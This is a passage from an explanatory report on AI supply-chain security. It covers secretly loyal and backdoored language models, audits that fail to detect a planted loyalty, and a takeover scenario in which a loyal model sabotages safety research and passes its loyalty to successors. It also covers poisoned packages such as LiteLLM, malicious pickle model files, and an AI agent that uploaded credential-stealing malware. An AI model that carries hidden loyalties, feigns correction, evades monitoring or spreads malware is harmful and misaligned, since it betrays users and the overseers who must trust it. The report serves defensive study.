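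A developer might also estimate a dataset's effect before training on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicted a 23.2% rate of panda preference in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, while keyword and meaning-based screens predicted none. The actual rate after training was 63.4%, so the method predicted the change but greatly underestimated it. For two smaller models, it took about 10% to 27% of the computing time needed for fine-tuning. A developer would have to apply it to the complete training mixture, since data like the Michael lists has no visible effect until it is combined with the rest.

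## Secret loyalties: models that covertly serve someone's interests

A secret loyalty is a model's trained disposition to covertly advance a particular actor's interests. It would be more useful to whoever planted it than a disposition to name Ronald Reagan as a favourite, which does not benefit Reagan. Researchers call the actor the principal, and it could be a government, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with enough influence over the model's training.

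A conventional backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed payload, whereas a loyal model may choose when to act and what to do. Loyalty also differs from bias, which doesn't have to serve anyone in particular. An assistant that leans left on taxation is biased, but one that plays down evidence against a single minister while treating the others even-handedly may be loyal. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of an intelligence-analysis model that is "blind" to anything that would incriminate the actor it favours.

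A company can also favour someone openly, such as in a published specification of how its model should behave. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call this an overt loyalty and think regulators, customers and the public may be able to deal with it. They can't respond to a loyalty they don't know about. Anthropic's two restrictions on military use were a disclosed policy in this sense.

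*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) compares loyalties on two axes taken from Kwon and colleagues. Activation breadth is the range of conditions in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions instead of giving a set response.

| | Set response | Model chooses its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Active only in certain conditions | An ordinary backdoor, such as running one command after a trigger | When the model recognises research on making AI safe, it sabotages the work and gives its successor the same loyalty |
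| Always active | The model drops its usual refusals whenever a request would help the principal | The model looks for ways to help the principal and takes any that it judges unlikely to be noticed |

Banerjee worries most about the three examples other than the ordinary backdoor.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it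 wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

xAI's standing instructions to the model did not mention Musk, and they told it to look for sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so turned to Musk when a question asked for its own opinion. xAI soon gave much the same explanation. According to its statement, quoted by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for the views of xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company".

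xAI treated the behaviour as a fault. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis, which could suppress the habit but would leave it in the weights. As The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) reports, xAI also promised a fix to the model itself.

Kwon and colleagues cite this behaviour as a reason to take secret loyalties seriously, but it meets only part of the definition. The model deferred to one identifiable person, Musk, and xAI had not disclosed this. However, the searches appeared in the reasoning that users could open and read, so the model was not concealing anything, and repeating Musk's opinion does little to advance his interests. The available evidence suggests an incidental weakness, closer to a bias than to a secret loyalty.

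There is little evidence about intent, however. If someone at xAI had wanted this result, users would have seen the same searches and the company could have issued the same statement. If the model had instead absorbed Musk's opinions during training, it would not have needed to search for them, and Willison would have had much less to find.

### Lamerton and Roger's test of auditing

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a known loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. They used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained each model to encourage political violence or sabotage only when the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician, whom they do not name. They wanted the model to act as an ordinary assistant in every other conversation.

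In 200 test conversations that met both conditions, the three models showed the planted behaviour 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations about the favoured politician with a user who was not extreme, and in at most 1% of those where an extreme user supported someone else. An AI judge scored the conversations. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50, and all five errors were false positives, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

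In these black-box audits, the auditors could converse with a model but not examine its weights or internal activity. Lamerton and Roger tried five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. These included asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers from each model at each level of knowledge.

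| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician whom the model favours | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

The zero results cover 1,350 answers. Petri, an automated auditor that holds unscripted conversations with a model, could not reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals at any of these levels.

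The audit was difficult even when Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the situation. The planted behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the trained models, but the original model with 1.5 billion weights, which had no loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. An auditor therefore has to compare the results with those from a clean model or those for other names. For the model with 7 billion weights, the static techniques produced evidence of loyalty to the right politician in 18% of answers, compared with 4% to 8% for four other people.

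These results do not show that the models were good at keeping a secret. Lamerton and Roger trained them to respond to certain users in a certain way, and describe no training in deflecting an auditor's questions. The models may simply have been unable to describe what they had learned. The loyalty was also so narrow that it would rarely appear unless an auditor posed as an extremist who supported the person the model was loyal to.

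The low rates in the last row of the table also understate what an auditor who had the right name could do. When asked directly, each of the three models gave at least three revealing answers out of 30, and the original models gave none. However, Lamerton and Roger could recognise a genuine revealing answer because they had planted the loyalty. Across all the static tests, their AI judge flagged 106 answers, 35 of them false alarms. An outside auditor would have to identify the false alarms without knowing what the loyalty was.

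Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on poisoned data diluted with ordinary chat logs, and these models still showed the planted behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
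|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is true for a sample of 100, but two harmless conversations in each sample also received the top rating. At that rate, a clean dataset of a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The poisoned conversations were also openly violent. The same reader would probably have missed data like that of Draganov and colleagues, who hid a preference in ordinary replies.

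### The argument for serious concern

The larger worry is a loyal model that helps to build other models. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson describes an AI company that hands almost all of its research to its own models. One of them is secretly loyal and tampers with development so that later models share its loyalty. Eventually every system the company makes serves the same principal, and together they seize power. Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and Banerjee's essay makes a similar case. The argument has five premises:

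1. Someone gains enough access to a model's training to change it.
2. That person can reliably instil a loyalty that survives the rest of the training.
3. Nobody can prove that the finished model has no such loyalty.
4. The model is capable enough, and has enough access, to act on the loyalty.
5. The model can pass the loyalty on to its successors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research by an international group of experts, concluded in February that the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established", although researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger's later experiment doesn't change that judgement much, because they trained their own copies of a public model and did not have to get past anyone's security.

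### Access to training

Banerjee and Aarne say states have the widest choice of attack routes, since they can break into a company's network, recruit an employee, deceive staff or compromise a supplier. Insiders already have access, while terrorists can reach little beyond public datasets. In his essay, Banerjee worries most about states and about the senior executives and technical leads of AI companies. These company leaders can use models that have no safeguards, can bypass security rules, and will be among the last people AI replaces.

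A government might not need to break into a company to get a model that covertly serves its interests. FAI notes that the institutions now placed to evaluate leading models for the US government all belong to the executive branch, which also buys the models and decides on export licences for chips. A company might therefore act on what it expects an administration to prefer, without being asked. FAI gives no example of a company planting a loyalty for this reason, but the conflict of interest is real. FAI proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress.

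In reply to the access premise, Banerjee argues that an attack on a model has a human attacker, whereas misalignment can arise in training without one. He expects the attacker to direct an automated AI researcher to do the work, so a company can look for the attack in its employees' conversations with its models. If it catches an employee, it can dismiss that person and retrain the model with more confidence, though states are harder to shut out. But Banerjee's list of likely attackers includes executives who can bypass monitoring, so reading chat logs would protect a company much better against its staff than against its leaders.

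### Instilling a loyalty that lasts

Training can teach a model something broader than the trainer intended. GPT-4o, for example, praised Nazi ideology after being trained on insecure code. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants Claude to favour North Korea's point of view on a few subjects. Claude might instead learn to support authoritarian governments in general, which users would soon notice.

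Banerjee doubts that this will stop attackers, because the planted traits in *Phantom Transfer* and in Lamerton and Roger's main models stayed on target. But those traits were only a stated favourite and encouragement of one kind of crime. One of Lamerton and Roger's comparison models, trained on simpler data, showed the planted behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians. Most of these politicians resembled the intended one, so the model seems to have learned a loyalty to a political camp. In Petri's conversations, the main models showed the planted behaviour less reliably than in the prepared tests, and it almost disappeared in the models trained on diluted data.

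A loyalty also takes more training data than a backdoor. After 896 training examples, the model with 7 billion weights produced a fixed sentence every time in response to a fixed phrase. The loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%. The 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues is therefore a poor guide to what a loyalty would require, and it is less likely that someone could plant one by posting text on the web.

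The loyalty must then survive later training. If an attacker plants it nine months into a year-long run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would also have to make the model incorrigible, meaning it resists correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Planting the loyalty at the end of the run would avoid this problem, but companies keep updating their models after release, and those updates could also remove it.

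Banerjee calls it reasonably straightforward to train a loyalty that stays directed at its intended target, but thinks a lone researcher probably couldn't instil a dangerous one without a lot of help from AI. Both claims can be true if the first is about narrow loyalties and the second about broad ones. It is still unclear whether anyone could instil a broad loyalty with current methods.

### Proving that a model has no loyalty

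No number of conversations can prove that a model has no secret loyalty, because the next one might activate it. In January 2026, Davidson thought that black-box audits of the time could probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's results, published four months later, are evidence against this for narrow loyalties. Davidson may still be right about always-active loyalties, which audits would have many more chances to detect.

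Banerjee disagrees with Lamerton and Roger about how hard it is to search for the principal a model secretly serves. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes everyone with access to training. He considers either number small enough to test. Lamerton and Roger warn that an auditor has to try every principal in every plausible situation, with about 20 conversations for each combination, and that this soon becomes impractical.

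With 100 candidate situations, an auditor would need 50,000 conversations to test 25 principals, which a large developer could automate, and 4 million to test 2,000. The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of situations. A short list of principals helps, but in Lamerton and Roger's tests, knowing the right name alone raised the detection rate from zero to at most 17%.

Defenders might also learn what to look for by planting loyalties themselves. If they have as much skill and computing power as the attacker, they can repeat the attacker's procedure and study the traces it leaves in a model. An attacker will often want to check that the model has the loyalty, so some test for it must exist, and defenders might find the same test. Banerjee describes this as a weak claim about what is possible, and it depends on guessing the procedure correctly. Methods that examine a model's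 internal activity may detect loyalties better than conversation alone.

Proof may be too high a standard. Banerjee aims to deter attackers, which requires only that they face a serious chance of discovery and a severe penalty.

### Acting on the loyalty and passing it on

Banerjee says any one of three abilities could make a secretly loyal model catastrophic: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, or control of robots or other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first and calls the persuasion threshold speculative. A model without these abilities could still do lesser harm. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tampering with a model that helps run an organisation's cyber defences could expose the organisation to other attacks.

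The model would also have to act without its overseers noticing. Banerjee compares it to a human sleeper agent whose thoughts a team is constantly reading, because developers can monitor a model's written reasoning and remove its private channels of communication. He expects the developers' advantage to shrink as models become more capable.

A loyal model that does AI research could tamper with its successor. Davidson describes two variants that begin with a password. In one, an insider puts the password into a code base or a standing instruction, and copies of the model that read it pass it to other copies, which also become loyal. In the other, the password only removes the model's safeguards, and the insider uses the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in the next one. Davidson considers the second variant less worrying but possibly harder to defend against.

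These are scenarios rather than experimental results. The closest evidence comes from subliminal learning, which is usually weak between models with different starting weights, such as a model and a successor trained from scratch. A loyalty would therefore probably not spread far by accident. The loyal model would have to tamper deliberately, and defenders could try to detect the tampering.

Companies or governments could also have models from several developers check one another's work. Banerjee argues that this works particularly well against secret loyalties, because a principal who compromises one company has probably not compromised the others, whereas misalignment might affect all of them for the same reason. But the check fails if one company pulls far ahead of its rivals, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

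### Whether security will be enough

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers argue that attackers will be able to give more capable models hidden objectives that are hard to detect, while others believe that security measures will protect AI systems from tampering. Davidson thinks the outcome depends on which measures a company takes.

In the safest case, the company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Davidson thinks defenders would then have a strong advantage. He also thinks companies will more likely than not have all three measures in place before the risk becomes catastrophic, because AI will speed up the engineering. Without the record of training data, he expects that the other two measures will eventually not be enough.

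He suspects that leading companies currently rely on audits alone. If so, an attacker could privately train a loyal copy of the model and swap it for the one that passed the audit, which would be easier than poisoning the training data.

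## Malicious code in the software that developers depend on

An attacker who wants to swap a model or edit its training data first needs access to the company's computers. A software package can provide that access because its code runs on the machine that installs it, usually with the permissions of whoever started the program. Attackers have compromised packages used in AI development several times since 2022.

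### From a source repository to a developer's machine

LiteLLM is an open-source Python program that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its maintainers keep the source code in a public GitHub repository. To release a new version, they start an automated build pipeline, which turns the source into a package, signs it and uploads it to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Developers can then run a single command to download the newest suitable version and its dependencies. Often this happens automatically, because many companies have pipelines that install packages afresh for every build.

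The code people install may therefore differ from the code they read on GitHub. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), which puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, warns about this mismatch. A signature doesn't rule out a mismatch, because it shows who or what produced the file, not whether its contents are safe.

### Names that lead to the wrong package

Some attackers register a name that people will mistake for a genuine project, rather than tampering with the project itself. In January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek was suddenly famous, someone uploaded packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI. According to the security company Positive Technologies, the packages were disguised as tools for using DeepSeek's models and copied the settings in which programs often keep passwords and access keys. PyPI's administrators removed them after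 about 200 downloads.

A developer who types the right package name can still get the wrong package, because the same name can exist on two registries. In December 2022 the nightly version of PyTorch, an experimental release that its maintainers update daily, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the maintainers hosted on their own registry. An outsider registered the unclaimed name on PyPI, and the installer downloaded that copy instead. From 25 to 30 December, people who used the standard installer to get the nightly version on Linux received a program that collected up to 1,000 files from their home folder, along with their SSH keys, which let one computer log in to another. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. The person responsible claimed to be a security researcher looking for this kind of confusion, though testing for it doesn't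 require collecting private keys.

Coding models have added a similar, unintended weakness, because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns an invented name can register it, and anyone who follows the recommendation will then install the attacker's package. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7% of the packages that the models recommended did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, so an attacker could find names worth registering by prompting the models.

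Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably invent fewer names, but coding agents can now install a package without a person reading its name first. In early 2024, the researcher Bar Lanyado showed that people follow models' advice to install packages with invented names. Lanyado registered one such name, "huggingface-cli", and uploaded an empty package, which was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the name into the public installation instructions for one of its projects.

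### Attacks through the genuine project

Malicious code reaches far more people when it arrives as an update to a package they already use. To publish such an update, an attacker needs the project's credentials or some control over its build.

The attacker who compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images, had both. In December 2024 they proposed a change to the project that caused one of its automated GitHub workflows to run the attacker's commands. They then tampered with the build cache, a store of files that the pipeline reuses from one build to the next (Gooding, 2024, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*). The pipeline then built malicious code into version 8.3.41, although the source on GitHub looked normal.

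That version was available for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). The next version, released three and a half hours after that one was removed, was also malicious. Two days later the attacker bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two more versions directly to PyPI, using stolen access tokens that the maintainers had not replaced. (An access token lets a program log in without a password.) The attack did not exploit a flaw in PyPI itself, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024).

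*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes a payload that mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines. Mining is easy to notice, and one user reported that the package was running a processor at 100%. Another noticed that the published code differed from the code on GitHub.

A project can also be compromised through a tool in its pipeline. LiteLLM's maintainers used Trivy, which scans software for known security flaws. In early 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole a Trivy access token through a misconfigured workflow, according to Akamai (2026). Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that on 19 March the attackers changed the version labels in one of Trivy's repositories to point to a malicious release. Pipelines that used those labels then ran malware that collected credentials.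 Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through packages on npm (the main JavaScript registry) and a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx.

The altered Trivy also exposed a PyPI token, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and on 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. Their malware ran whenever Python started, but a bug made it start another copy of Python, which ran the malware again. One user's machine ran out of memory, and the user traced the problem to LiteLLM. Without the bug, the malicious versions might have gone unnoticed for longer. A similar bug had exposed Thompson's compiler at Bell Labs. The attackers then used a maintainer's account to suppress the warning and make 70 of the company's private repositories public, according to Proulx (2026).

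*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but Snyk says about three hours. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the attackers may also have obtained credentials from hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. Four days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that data from some of the affected organisations had appeared online.

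### The LiteLLM release of October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's maintainers moved to a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026). Seven months later, an attacker used the company's own pipeline to publish malware.

Jensen and Wang (2026) give the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal platform on which AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. Staff quickly noticed the error, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

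On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed a token to submit their changes, but one with narrow permissions would have been enough. This one came from the organisation owner's account, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. It also let the attacker make sensitive changes without the second proof of identity that GitHub usually requests, because GitHub treats such a token as having already passed that check.

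The attacker then ran automated jobs that sent out the secrets stored in LiteLLM's build system, and deleted the records minutes later, according to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The secrets included two engineers' tokens. The attacker searched the company's other internal systems mainly for tokens that give access to AI models.

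On 21 October the attacker tried to make the pipeline take its source code from a different repository. The change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. From then on, the pipeline used "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm".

As a last safeguard, a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, however, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, and any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate tokens because this left a less suspicious record.

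The pipeline published version 1.107.0 on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and ready-to-run copies (Docker images) six minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The Docker images stayed available for almost another hour while staff woke the people who had access to the Docker registry.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the release with the public source and found one extra line in the build settings of the accompanying source archive. The malware itself appeared only in the finished package. That package installed files that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware ran even when someone started a Python program unrelated to LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed this method for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM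 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*. One part of the malware collected SSH keys, cloud logins, browser passwords and keys for AI services. Another stayed active in the background and checked every hour for new code to download and run.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much smaller, since one company's pipeline may download the same package many times. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could run. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

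| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | A scanning tool that attackers had altered | A master key that the company had exposed and not revoked |
| Route to PyPI | An exposed PyPI token | The company's own release pipeline |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes or about three hours | About one hour and 45 minutes |
| First warning | A bug that used up a user's memory | A report from a security researcher |
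| Suspects | TeamPCP; Australian police have charged two alleged members | Unknown |

A check that a package came from the official pipeline can catch an upload made with a stolen token, but it would not have caught the October release, which LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published". The company has since stopped storing a signing key, so there is no longer one to steal, but an attacker who controls the pipeline can still use it to sign a malicious version.

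Developers could also wait before installing updates. A delay of two or three days would have protected them from both LiteLLM attacks and from the Ultralytics versions that Snyk timed, though perhaps not from the fake torchtriton. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. The malware in the earlier attacks was unusually easy to notice.

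### Packages that spread themselves

Shai-Hulud, malware that appeared on npm in September 2025, spread automatically from one project to the next. When a developer installed an infected package, the malware looked for that developer's publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of the developer's own packages. People who installed those were infected in turn. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in the first wave.

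Later versions reached AI software. On 11 May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud attack put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including the official package for using models from Mistral AI, a French developer. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service directly and doesn't install the package.

In October a related worm infected the developer kit of Tensorlake, a company that provides cloud services and isolated environments for running code. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), the attacker added the malicious files to the project's repository under a maintainer's name, and the project's release workflow published them a day later. The malware collected configuration files for Claude and several AI coding tools, among many other things. It also changed project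 settings to run again whenever someone opened the project in Claude Code or the editor VS Code, so removing the infected package would not have been enough to stop it.

The Tensorlake worm could create valid-looking provenance records for the versions it republished. It also kept testing any GitHub token it had stolen, and if the owner revoked the token, it would run more of the attacker's code, probably to destroy data. A victim would therefore have to disconnect the infected machine before revoking anything, even though LiteLLM's mistake in May was to leave an exposed key active.

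### From stolen access to an altered model

All of these attackers wanted something they could use quickly, mostly credentials, but computing power in the Ultralytics case. They breached the integrity of the software to breach the confidentiality of whatever was on the machine. None of the investigators reported an altered dataset or model, and any models on the machine may have been untouched.

Attackers could also use the same access for tampering. Most training programs are written in Python, so malware that runs whenever Python starts would also run inside a training job. It could change examples as the program loads them, or weights as the program saves them. Disconnecting the training machines from the internet would stop the malware from sending out passwords, but it could still make changes it already carried instructions for.

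Attackers could also poison training data using stolen cloud logins, because companies often keep the data in cloud storage. Someone with permission to edit the finished dataset could add poisoned documents directly, without having to post comments on other people's web pages. They could add as many as Hu and colleagues used for their most effective backdoor, which is only about 400 megabytes of text, after the rest of the data had been filtered.

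An attacker could also use LiteLLM more subtly, to poison training data. LiteLLM passes requests to models and returns their answers, so a developer could use it to collect a teacher model's answers for post-training. A compromised copy could alter some of those answers before returning them. The poisoned examples would appear to come from the teacher, even though the teacher and the developer's own code were both clean.

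Tampering is still much harder than theft. The attacker has to understand how a particular company trains its models and make a change that survives the rest of training, and may have to do this before the company replaces its stolen credentials. Tampering also pays badly, as Banerjee and Aarne argued, and the attempts to run AI models on stolen Amazon accounts fit that view.

A government might be more patient. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked the recent surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group. An attacker's aims can also change after the break-in. The October malware checked for new instructions every hour, so whoever controlled it could have switched from stealing passwords to editing files without compromising another package.

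The lack of any known case is fairly weak evidence that no one has tried. The published investigations focus on how the attackers got in and which secrets they took, and most of the affected organisations have said nothing about what happened on their machines. A company that replaced every password after the March attack would have shut the attackers out without learning whether they had edited a dataset. To find out, it would have to compare hashes of its data and weights with hashes recorded before the attack and stored where the attackers could not change them.

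## Tampered model files and weights

A company can compare hashes to check whether its own weights have changed. A downloaded model is harder to check, because somebody may have tampered with it before the download. The file may run malicious code when someone opens it, or the weights may contain hidden behaviour. Even if the weights are sound, something that comes with them, such as a prompt template or an adapter, may change what the model does. No single check covers all of these cases. A malware scanner can't find a backdoor in the weights, and a hash of the weights doesn't reveal an altered template.

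### Model files that run code

Many model files run code when they are loaded, even though weights are only numbers and shouldn't require it. This happens because their developers saved them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out as it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name and another calls it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that genuine models use these instructions to rebuild their contents, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs any command on the computer of anyone who loads the model.

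Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file holds weights and no instructions, so loading it can't call an attacker's function. But in March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By default, PyTorch now loads pickle files in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one model that this mode would reject. Some libraries switch the mode off so their models will load.

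A format's safety also depends on the software that reads it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw from early 2025 that let a model in the supposedly safe .keras format run an attacker's code, even with the loader's safe mode on.

The malicious code can also be in a separate file. Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's loading software runs if the user sets the trust_remote_code option. In November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model whose configuration file directed the loader to code that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). This code ran before the loader read any weights. The agent ran the code on its own machine and so published its own access key and database password. Five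 hours later it uploaded another model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day.

### How many uploads are malicious

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) loaded and ran 145,000 models in an isolated process and recorded what each one did to the computer. They found 41 malicious models among the 105,000 from Hugging Face and none among the 40,000 from two other sites, ModelScope and Kaggle. The table compares this search with other searches of Hugging Face.

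| Search | Models | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug, an earlier tool cited by Ali and Case | More than 705,000 | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Digregorio and colleagues, repositories last updated in 2025 | 77,974 | 23 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Ali and Case, uploads from 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ali and Case, further scanning to 19 August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | 1 in 2,100 |

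Later searches found higher rates, but they used different methods, so the increase doesn't show that attacks are becoming more common. Digregorio and colleagues, for instance, only loaded the models, while 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found did nothing harmful until someone ran them. The counts are also incomplete. When Ali and Case also checked 10,000 of their models with ordinary scanners, they confirmed eight malicious ones, only five of which their own method had found.

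However, Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was presented as a Qwen2 model, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. It gave the attacker a command line on the victim's computer. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it.

Most scanners read a file without loading it and look for the names of dangerous functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, found only 56% of the 41 malicious models, because attackers can use a function that is not on its list or compress the file in a way it can't read. Running the model avoids these problems but misses code that runs only on a particular input or date. The result also depends on the test machine. In a separate test on Linux, Ali and Case's tool missed four malicious files written for Windows.

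### Abandoned account names

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that a stranger can take over the name of a trusted model. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, anyone can register the author's name again and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that still request the old model will then download the new one.

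Users may notice the deletion, because their programs stop working until somebody takes the name. They get no such warning if the author first moved the model to another account, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. The redirect lasts until a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. On each platform, they took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them, and gained access to the environment where the platform ran it. Google now checks daily for models without an author and blocks them. Thousands of open-source projects also contained names that a stranger could register. A program can avoid the problem by using a hash to request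 an exact version, because a stranger's upload would have a different hash.

### Edited and substituted weights

An attacker with access to a company's stored weights could edit them directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits easy to notice. Setting many weights to zero leaves visible zeros in the file. Adding random noise makes the model's predictions worse, and a sudden jump in error would stand out because developers save copies of a model throughout training and record the error of each.

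They worry more about the kind of swap Davidson describes, in which an attacker substitutes a separately trained model. The substitute wouldn't have suspicious zeros, and its error could match the original's. For example, the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. But a careful edit could be just as hard to notice, because fine-tuning the genuine weights on a little poisoned data also produces a model that works normally. Whether the attacker edits the weights or replaces them, how easily the change is noticed depends on how much it harms ordinary performance.

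Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording and signing a hash of the weights at each stage of development. The company can then detect a substitution without knowing how the substitute behaves. For a downloaded model, a reference hash on the site that hosts it may not be safe enough, since AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself in 2026 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

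Converting the weights to another format or quantizing them changes the file, so it no longer matches the recorded hash. Whoever does this has to test the new file and record a new hash, because the earlier tests apply only to the old file.

### Altered prompt templates

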